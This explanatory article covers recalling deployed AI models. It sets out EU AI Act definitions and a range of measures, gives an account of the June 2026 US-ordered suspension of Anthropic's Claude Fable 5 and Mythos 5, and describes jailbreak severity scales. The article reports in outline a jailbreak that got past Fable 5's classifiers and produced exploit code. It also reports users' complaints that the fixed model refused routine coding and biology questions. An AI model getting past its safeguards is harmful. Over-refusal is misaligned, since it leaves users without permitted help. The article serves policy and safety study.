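# Recalling a deployed AI model: legal powers and practical steps

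## What it means to recall an AI model

Recalling an AI model means taking it out of use after its developer has released it, as manufacturers have long done with cars, medicines and toys. The idea applies to AI because testing before release does not catch everything. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives two reasons for this. Testers miss some dangers because far more people use a model after release than in a laboratory, with more tools and for more purposes. A model can also become more capable after release, when outsiders connect it to new tools or the developer updates it.

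Recalling a deployed AI model was hypothetical until June 2026, when a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to shut off two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic used the product-safety term, objecting to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

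The steps needed to recall an AI model depend on where it runs and who holds a copy of it. There is usually no object to bring back, as there is when a car is recalled to a workshop.

### Models, systems and the people in between

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, an algorithm adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the program performs well. Nobody writes its rules by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training.

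Most users have no direct access to a model's weights. The developer keeps them on servers that it or a cloud partner controls and offers access to the model through an application programming interface (API), a set of rules by which one piece of software communicates with another. A customer's program sends a request over the internet, and the servers run the model on it and return the answer. A model offered this way is an API model. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", though most of their developers don't publish the training code or data.

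A model is also distinct from the product people use. Bengio and colleagues explain that GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The difference matters for a recall because OpenAI could in principle close ChatGPT and keep selling GPT-5 to business customers, or replace the model inside ChatGPT and leave the product running.

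The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes the same distinction. According to *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when other parts, such as a user interface, are added. The recital also lists the ways a model can reach the market: through software libraries, through an API, by direct download or as a physical copy. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, adds that a model counts as placed on the EU market when a system that uses it goes on sale there, including through an API.

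Several parties can stand between a model's weights and the person using it. The provider develops the model and places it on the market under its own name. A cloud reseller may offer the same model to its own customers, sometimes from its own data centres. The AI Act's nearest term for a reseller is "distributor", but the definition covers only those who make an AI system available, and a reseller may be selling access to a model that is not part of a system. A deployer is a business, public body or person that uses an AI system in its work, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot. The Act calls a company that builds a product on somebody else's model a "downstream provider". The user, at the end of the chain, may not know whose model they are using. At each link, somebody could cut off access to the model but might not hear that they should.

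### Recall and withdrawal in the AI Act

The EU AI Act defines recall and withdrawal in Article 3. Point 16, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a recall as any measure that aims to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use once it has been "made available to deployers". Point 17 defines a withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. A recall therefore applies to systems that customers already have, while a withdrawal keeps more systems from reaching them. The marked-up copy of *Article 3* on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows that the 2026 amendments to the Act left both definitions unchanged.

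Both definitions refer to AI systems, but *Article 93*, on the European Commission's site, uses the same terms for general-purpose AI models (models able to do many different tasks). Under this article, the Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The article does not explain what recalling a model means, although the drafters extended neighbouring definitions, such as "placing on the market", to cover models as well as systems.

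The gap causes few problems for an API model, since "disabling the use" describes fairly well what happens when a provider switches the model off. The definition is harder to apply to open weights, because returning a file achieves nothing if the sender keeps a copy, and each person who holds a copy decides whether to take it out of service. But the definition covers measures that aim at these results, whether or not they succeed. A provider that deleted its download page and asked every known holder to erase the file would arguably have carried out a recall in the legal sense, even if thousands of copies kept running.

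A smaller problem is that the Act's term "deployers" excludes anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity, such as a person chatting with an AI at home. On a literal reading, a system used only by private individuals has not been "made available to deployers", so the definition of recall would not cover it, though a court might well reject that reading.

Broader definitions avoid both difficulties. A recall is any measure that ends or disables the use of a model already in users' hands, and the word is also the general name for the subject. A withdrawal stops further supply but leaves existing copies and users unaffected. For an API model, that would mean refusing new customers, and for an open-weight model, removing the download. A suspension is a recall meant to last only until certain conditions are met. The June 2026 shutdown turned out to be a suspension. According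 to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic restored customer access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

### The range of measures

A full recall is rarely the only choice. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, list some twenty restrictions that a provider can place on a model it serves over an API, and combine with one another. Together with the legal categories above, they form a rough scale from mild to severe:

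- Added safeguards. The model stays available but does less. The provider filters dangerous outputs, caps the number of prompts per hour, or stops the model from browsing the web and using other tools.
- Restriction to certain users. A blocklist shuts out particular people or groups. An allowlist does the reverse and keeps the model only for those the provider has approved, such as outside auditors or an emergency service that depends on it.
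- Rollback. The provider replaces the current version with an earlier one. This helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, and where that is unclear the provider may have to pull several versions at once.
- Suspension. Everyone loses the model for a time, perhaps until an independent reviewer approves its return.
- Withdrawal. New customers cannot get the model, while those who have it keep it.
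- Recall. Existing users lose the model too, with no promise that it will come back.
- Deletion of the weights. The provider erases the files, or physically destroys the equipment that holds them. After this nobody can restore the model without a surviving copy or a new training run.

The middle of this order is debatable. A business that runs on a model would much rather see it withdrawn than suspended, because a withdrawal leaves the business's own service untouched. The scale also mixes how many users a measure affects with how permanent it is. For example, an allowlist of ten names amounts to a recall for everyone else.

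People disagree about whether "recall" should cover minor fixes such as software patches. The AI ethicist Tartaro, in *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems*, adapts an international standard on consumer product recalls to AI and treats recall as a last resort. But Tartaro's examples of how an organisation would recall a cloud-based system include patching and rollback as well as remote deactivation, and users might barely notice a patch. Carmakers and regulators have had the same disagreement. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) recount that Tesla updated the Autopilot software in its cars over the air without telling owners or the US road-safety regulator, which replied that the law required the company to initiate a recall by notifying the agency. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has called the term "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for such fixes. The regulator's concern about notice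 also applies to AI. If a provider can repair a dangerous model without telling customers, they never learn that they spent weeks relying on a faulty one. Still, a patch that leaves the model in use is a safeguard, not a recall in the sense above. A rollback does count as a recall, because it withdraws the newer version.

### Voluntary, negotiated and ordered recalls

A provider can recall a model on its own initiative. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model that made up facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been public long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will be more hesitant to shut down a model when doing so would break thousands of customers' applications and send those customers to a competitor.

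In a negotiated recall, a regulator and a provider agree on what will happen, but the regulator can still use its formal powers if needed. The AI Act allows for this. Before the Commission requests a measure, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding.

A provider ordered to recall a model is legally required to act, though it may have considerable freedom in how it does so. The recall can reach much further than the text of the order. Anthropic said the June 2026 order concerned only foreign nationals, but that the net effect was to force it to disable both models for everyone.

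A recall differs from a retirement in its reason. Providers routinely retire old models when newer ones have replaced them and the computers they run on are worth more for other uses. They announce a date in advance, and customers move over. A recall can be technically the same act, but it responds to a danger, a fault or a breach of law, and the reason is usually clear from the notice that customers get. A company that preferred not to discuss a fault could bring a planned retirement forward, and outsiders would have trouble telling the difference.

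### What an order can aim at

A government that wants to stop the use of a model can direct its order at the weights, at access to the running model, or at the outputs.

An order about the weights applies to the model as something that somebody possesses. It might forbid the provider from publishing the file or sending it to a partner's data centre abroad, or require the provider to delete it. Such an order can leave an API service unaffected, because a customer in another country can use the model without receiving the weights.

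An access order governs who may use the model, wherever its weights are stored. The June 2026 order was of this type. It covered access by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. In its statement, Anthropic did not mention any demand to delete the weights or hand them over.

Outputs are the text, code or images that the model produces. An order could require a provider to block some of them while keeping the model in service. O'Brien and colleagues give computer code that looks like malware and the genetic sequences of viruses as examples of what a filter might catch. Users keep any outputs they have already saved, even after the most drastic recall.

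Much of the legal argument over recalls depends on distinguishing between a model's weights, remote access to the model, and its outputs. A statute about the transfer of goods or technology fits a file of weights fairly well. It fits remote access much less well, because the user receives only the model's answers. In the United States, a limit on outputs may invite a free-speech challenge because it restricts information, whereas an order to secure a file would not.

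### API and open-weight release

The provider of an API model can shut off access to it. Where a partner has its own access to the weights, the partner has to act as well, so O'Brien and colleagues urge developers to take care with such arrangements. Access can still end quickly. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, and Claude's landing page showed one of the models as unavailable within hours, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Shutting off access is enough only if nobody has stolen the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but they judged that current security might not stop the most capable attackers.

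A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to switch the model off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. After release, the developer can no longer decide who gets access, monitor how people use the model or roll it back. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it.

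Companies other than the developer can still limit some access to an open-weight model. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the files down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers, though a determined person can still find a copy elsewhere. Many people also use open-weight models through a company that runs them as an online service, and that company can cut off its customers. The largest open-weight models also need so much computing power and expertise that Tse and colleagues judge the risk of deliberate misuse to lie mainly with well-resourced actors.

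| | API model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can switch it off | The provider, together with any cloud partner that runs its own copy | Nobody for all copies; each holder for their own, and hosting sites for the downloads they offer |
| How fast | Within hours, as in June 2026 | A hosting site can remove a download quickly; use of existing copies has no end date |
| What remains afterwards | The weights on the provider's and partners' servers, unless they delete them; outputs that users saved | Every downloaded copy and modified version; outputs that users saved |

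## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. They also block many harmless requests. Anthropic and the government disagreed over how badly a jailbreak had weakened those safeguards, and over how the company responded when officials raised the jailbreak.

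### Strained relations before the release

Officials were already uneasy about who could use Anthropic's strongest models. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, to 12 US technology and financial firms to find and patch security flaws in their own software, and then to some 40 more US software companies. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic next gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, which the administration approved. The company then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Separately,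 Anthropic was in court with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework under which developers offer the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites several sources who said the government had made clear to Anthropic that its new release would be the first test case. A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had warned the government of the release date several times and met no objection.

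### From release to cut-off, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and resells Anthropic's models through its cloud business.

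Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday 11 June its chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the government. Herrera and Nolan report that he mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Amazon may not have acted solely on its own initiative, since *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

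At 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, the government telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other executives argued their case to officials that afternoon. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. By about 10 pm users had lost access.

The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and it warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Lutnick did give a general reason in it, writing that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models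 being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Americans lost access too because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. US export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Such a block would also have left Anthropic's own foreign staff with access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal checks on users' nationality. A provider with such checks could have complied by cutting off only some of its customers.

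### Two accounts of the same day

Anthropic gave its account in a public statement that night, and people close to the company added details to Axios and Fox Business. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's main account the next day in a post on X, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports at length. Unnamed officials supported his account in interviews with Fox Business, Axios and Politico.

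| | Anthropic and people close to it | Sacks and administration officials |
|---|---|---|
| When talks began | The 1 pm call came without warning | Officials had spent hours on Friday asking the company to act |
| What the government asked | Take the models down within 90 minutes, because of a "national security threat" that callers did not explain | Fix the jailbreak or take the model down |
| How Anthropic responded | Executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything | Amodei refused, and the company brushed off the concerns |
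| What evidence there was | The government offered only verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak | Amazon's findings were proof enough |
| How serious the jailbreak was | Narrow; it turned up minor flaws that other public models can also find | Serious, because it opened the way to a cyberweapon |

The two sides also disagreed about where Amodei was. An official told Fox Business that the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was any retreat.

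Anthropic did not take Fable 5 down when officials first asked, which supports one part of Sacks's account. The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 pm, and the model stayed online until well after the letter arrived. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull it voluntarily.

It is less clear whether Anthropic also refused to repair the model. Herrera and Nolan spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides, and in their reconstruction the administration did offer a choice between fixing the model and removing it. The claim that Anthropic had no details is only partly true, since Amazon had already told it about the jailbreak and its executives were discussing Amazon's findings with officials that same day. But Anthropic could hardly have repaired the model within 90 minutes.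 Its eventual repair was part of a settlement reached 18 days later. Officials may have interpreted Anthropic's position, that it couldn't fix the problem by half past two and didn't think a shutdown was warranted, as a refusal, while Anthropic saw it as the start of a conversation.

The public evidence favours Anthropic on the seriousness of the jailbreak. The company says that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. It also says that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, people could still get that ability from other models after Fable 5 went offline. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Moussouris thought the researchers had asked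 the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

This evidence has weaknesses. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and gave Moussouris the report to read, while Amazon has declined to discuss its exchanges with the government. In its first statement, Anthropic mentioned only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It mentioned the code demonstrating an exploit in a later account. Administration officials made a much stronger claim to Fox Business, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. An official told Axios that other companies' models were less capable than Mythos and so did not pose the same threat. This explains why the government singled out Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the jailbreak exposed the abilities that set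 Mythos apart.

The news outlet Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. A Chinese connection remains unconfirmed. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

Some critics suspected instead that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who served briefly in the Trump administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any link to the company's earlier disputes with the government. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition in its publicity.

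Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). But several senior officials outside Commerce, including Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, joined the calls on the day of the order, as IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* notes.

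### Negotiations and partial clearance

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that company representatives met Commerce officials the next day, by which time more than 100 cybersecurity experts had called for the government to reverse the order. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. Officials reportedly insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no current model can provide.

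The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials in the next round while Amodei took a hands-off role, and that people close to the talks thought this had reduced friction.

On 26 June, Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first. This order makes sense if the government was worried about who could reach the model's hacking abilities, because it could approve Mythos 5 users by name but not the public that used Fable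 5.

### The terms of return

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, after it had been unavailable for just under three weeks. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk of their reaching users the controls are meant to exclude.

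According to Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Sobhan notes that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed. The second condition gives the department considerable discretion.

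Anthropic published a more detailed list of commitments the same day:

- Early access. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, government partners can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
- Information sharing. Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing.
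- Joint research. It will set up teams to work on shared government priorities and provide computing power for government tests.
- Common standards. It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic describes the list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. It had already worked with the government for nearly two years on testing models before release. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a shared scale for judging the severity of jailbreaks.

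The technical fix was a new classifier trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that any information the model gives in the remaining cases lacks the detail a cyberattacker would need. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more. The 99% figure covers one known technique, and Anthropic says that making a model fully resistant to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The government therefore accepted much less than the unbreakable guardrails it had reportedly demanded two weeks before.

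Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, tried both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair report, the department had shut down a model whose original safeguards its own specialists rated highly. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, so this view is compatible with Amazon's finding, but it makes the order look more severe.

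### Consequences for users and cloud partners

The "hundreds of millions of people" in Anthropic's statement describes how widely the company had made the model available, not how many people relied on it. Fable 5 had been public for little more than three days, so few businesses can have rebuilt their products around it, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed online. The same order a year after release would have done much more damage. Still, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were already using Fable 5 when it went offline. Anthropic's many foreign-born employees also lost a tool they needed for their work.

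Customers who bought access through a cloud company waited longer than those who bought it directly from Anthropic. On 30 June Anthropic gave a date for restoring access on its own platforms, but said only that it would restore access on Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "as quickly as possible". *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that service on those three platforms resumed soon afterwards. Mythos 5 returned more slowly still. When the controls ended, Anthropic had restored it only for the approved US organisations and was still working with the government on access for other partners, including those abroad.

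Within days of Fable 5's return, some users reported that it was worse than before the shutdown, restricting more coding tasks and refusing basic biology questions. The coding complaints fit what Anthropic had said about the new classifier, and the company promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests. The biology complaints are harder to trace to the settlement, because the new classifier targeted cybersecurity and Fable 5 had restricted some biology questions from the start. Users had also called its safeguards too broad before the shutdown.

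Other complaints were about price. Anthropic at first let subscribers on most paid plans use up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. It later extended this access to 12 July.

### Reactions abroad and in the industry

The order made no exception for allied countries, so their citizens and companies lost access too, although their governments had no part in the decision. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the episode a "wake-up call". Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". In Britain, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat drew a similar lesson about sovereignty, but also faulted the UK for putting safety rules ahead of building its own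 capable AI. Nolan reports that the shutdown strengthened calls for "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should control the models and computers it depends on. It is unclear whether European countries could build a substitute, and worried customers may instead keep a second American supplier.

Other US developers saw that the government might restrict their models too. An administration official told Axios that any future model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration before release. A person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, then released it more widely in July. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". Anthropic also wanted a different process,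 having long accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with transparent and fair procedures.

The shutdown came at an awkward time for Anthropic. The company had filed confidentially to go public earlier in June, soon after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Its prospectus, which Reuters saw in October, lists the June order among the government actions that could hurt the business. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), the company told investors that similar actions could happen again and could do "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome.

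## Grading the danger and choosing a measure

Every advanced model has faults that a determined user can exploit, so finding one cannot by itself justify a recall. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* recounts. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that British government testers took less than six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, meaning a single technique that unlocks many different forbidden requests. A provider or regulator therefore has to judge how dangerous a particular fault is before deciding how to respond.

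### What makes a fault dangerous

An assessor first needs to know what kind of harm the fault could cause. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some company safety frameworks separate deliberate misuse from unintended harm. The distinction affects the remedy, since a filter that blocks requests for malware would not help a bank whose model miscalculates loans. The assessor then needs to judge how severe the harm could be. Anthropic does not treat a trick that makes Claude reveal its hidden instructions as a security risk, whereas help with a biological weapon could contribute to mass deaths.

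The people exposed to danger are harder to count for a model than for a medicine. A contaminated drug mostly endangers the people who take it, but the victims of a cyberattack planned with a chatbot may never have used one, so the number of subscribers is a poor measure of the danger. A better estimate would combine how many people could carry out the misuse with how many targets they could reach. The estimate depends partly on how easily others can reproduce the fault. The provider has time to repair the model if the technique takes specialists months to find, but not if anybody can copy a prompt from a website.

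The assessor also has to ask what the model adds to the tools people already have. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a recall does little to hinder them. The answer changes over time, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that an advanced hacking capability today may become routine defensive practice later. The comparison can also give every developer an excuse not to recall its model, because each can point to a competitor's equally dangerous one, even when all the models together have made attacks much easier.

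### The FDA's recall classes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has graded recalls of food, drugs and medical devices since the 1970s. The regulations, in eCFR's *Title 21*, define three classes:

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm to health or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote.
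- Class III: the product is not likely to harm anyone's health.

The recall class is based on a health hazard evaluation. Under the regulation, reproduced in LegalFix's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, an ad hoc committee of FDA scientists considers whether the product has already caused disease or injury, and whether existing conditions could make it more dangerous. The scientists must support their conclusions with documentation as far as possible, or say that they are giving an opinion. FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* lists other factors they assess, including how serious the hazard is for the people at risk, how likely it is, and what its immediate and long-term consequences would be.

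FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* gives the committee two working days from a recall recommendation to finish its evaluation, unless it needs more information. Staff normally assign a class within two days after that. If the agency has graded basically the same defect in a similar product, it reuses the earlier evaluation. When new evidence keeps arriving, the committee meets at least every two weeks to reconsider.

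A class grades the hazard but does not determine whether a recall should happen. For the FDA, a recall involves a product that breaks the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action. The term also covers repairs made where the product is, so it would include a software patch. If a company removes a product over a minor violation, or none, the agency calls it a "market withdrawal". The class helps determine how far down the supply chain a recall should reach, but under the manual, each recall needs its own strategy.

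AI regulators could copy much of this, especially the deadlines, the use of precedents and the separation between scientists who grade a hazard and officials who act on it. An AI assessor also needs to compare the model with other products. The FDA's factors omit this comparison, since a contaminated medicine is no safer when a competitor's is also contaminated.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

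That comparison is central to the shared scale Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic outlined four criteria on 30 June 2026 and published a fuller draft within days. The draft's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores.

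| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners, public exploit kits or other available models can do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many offensive tasks |
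| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

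If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score across the axes sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the model revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is possible in the near term, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes two further examples from the draft. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a database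 attack copied from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

Anthropic is an interested party. It drafted the scale during a dispute over its own product, and the rule that stops scoring at zero capability gain matches its main defence in that dispute. Its partners also sell AI models or access to them. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) supports the scale but objects to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, because a company that boasts of withstanding attacks has a reason to understate the ones that succeed. It calls for an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them and alert every affected developer. Until one exists, it proposes that researchers be able to appeal a developer's grade to an outside expert, and that developers publish how often they overrule the expert.

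They also found that some reports never reach a grader. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the developer now called SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Anthropic lets anyone report jailbreaks of Fable 5 that enable hacking without a confidentiality agreement, but requires one for its programme on chemical and biological weapons.

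Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls the four criteria a good start but argues that they leave out where the model is running. A jailbreak that does little damage in a customer-service chatbot could do a great deal in a model that controls a company's servers. The older scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), had a similar weakness because it rated flaws in isolation. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using it to set federal repair deadlines. The newsletter wants an independent standards group to own the jailbreak scale and favours OWASP, a software-security organisation. Its writer has an interest too, having helped found a competing project at OWASP.

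CNAS proposes different axes and would have government agencies do the grading. Its "universality", "unlocks" and "diffusion" roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability, although universality also covers dangerous subjects other than hacking. The fourth axis, "depth", measures whether a jailbreak lasts for only one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Anthropic's draft has no equivalent. Depth seems a useful addition, since a serious cyberattack usually takes many steps.

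### Scoring the June 2026 jailbreak

An assessor would grade the jailbreak that led to the June 2026 shutdown very differently depending on whose account of the facts they accept. The ratings below are estimates. The FDA classes apply only by analogy, with harm to health replaced by harm to computer systems and the people who rely on them.

| | If Anthropic is right | If the officials are right |
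|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero: weaker public models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration code | At or near the top: the workaround opened up Mythos's full hacking abilities |
| Breadth | Low: several flaws, but only one borderline kind of behaviour | High: the same workaround served many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Unclear | Unclear |
| Discoverability | At or near zero: Amazon reported the technique privately | Higher: Amazon and five other companies found a workaround |
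| CJS level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |
| FDA class, by analogy | Class III | Class I |

Capability gain matters most. If the assessor accepts Anthropic's figures, which show no advantage to attackers from the jailbreak, the assessment stops there and the other disagreements become irrelevant. But if the jailbreak gave attackers even a small advantage, all four axes would count, and a low or medium rating would be plausible. An assessor would therefore want to know how Anthropic ran its comparison. A weaker model has an easier task if testers point it to the faulty code than if it must search the whole program. An independent laboratory could settle much of the argument by giving every model the same code and instructions.

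The discoverability score could change overnight without any change to the model. The technique scored at or near zero while Amazon kept it to itself, but it would have received the maximum score if someone had posted it online.

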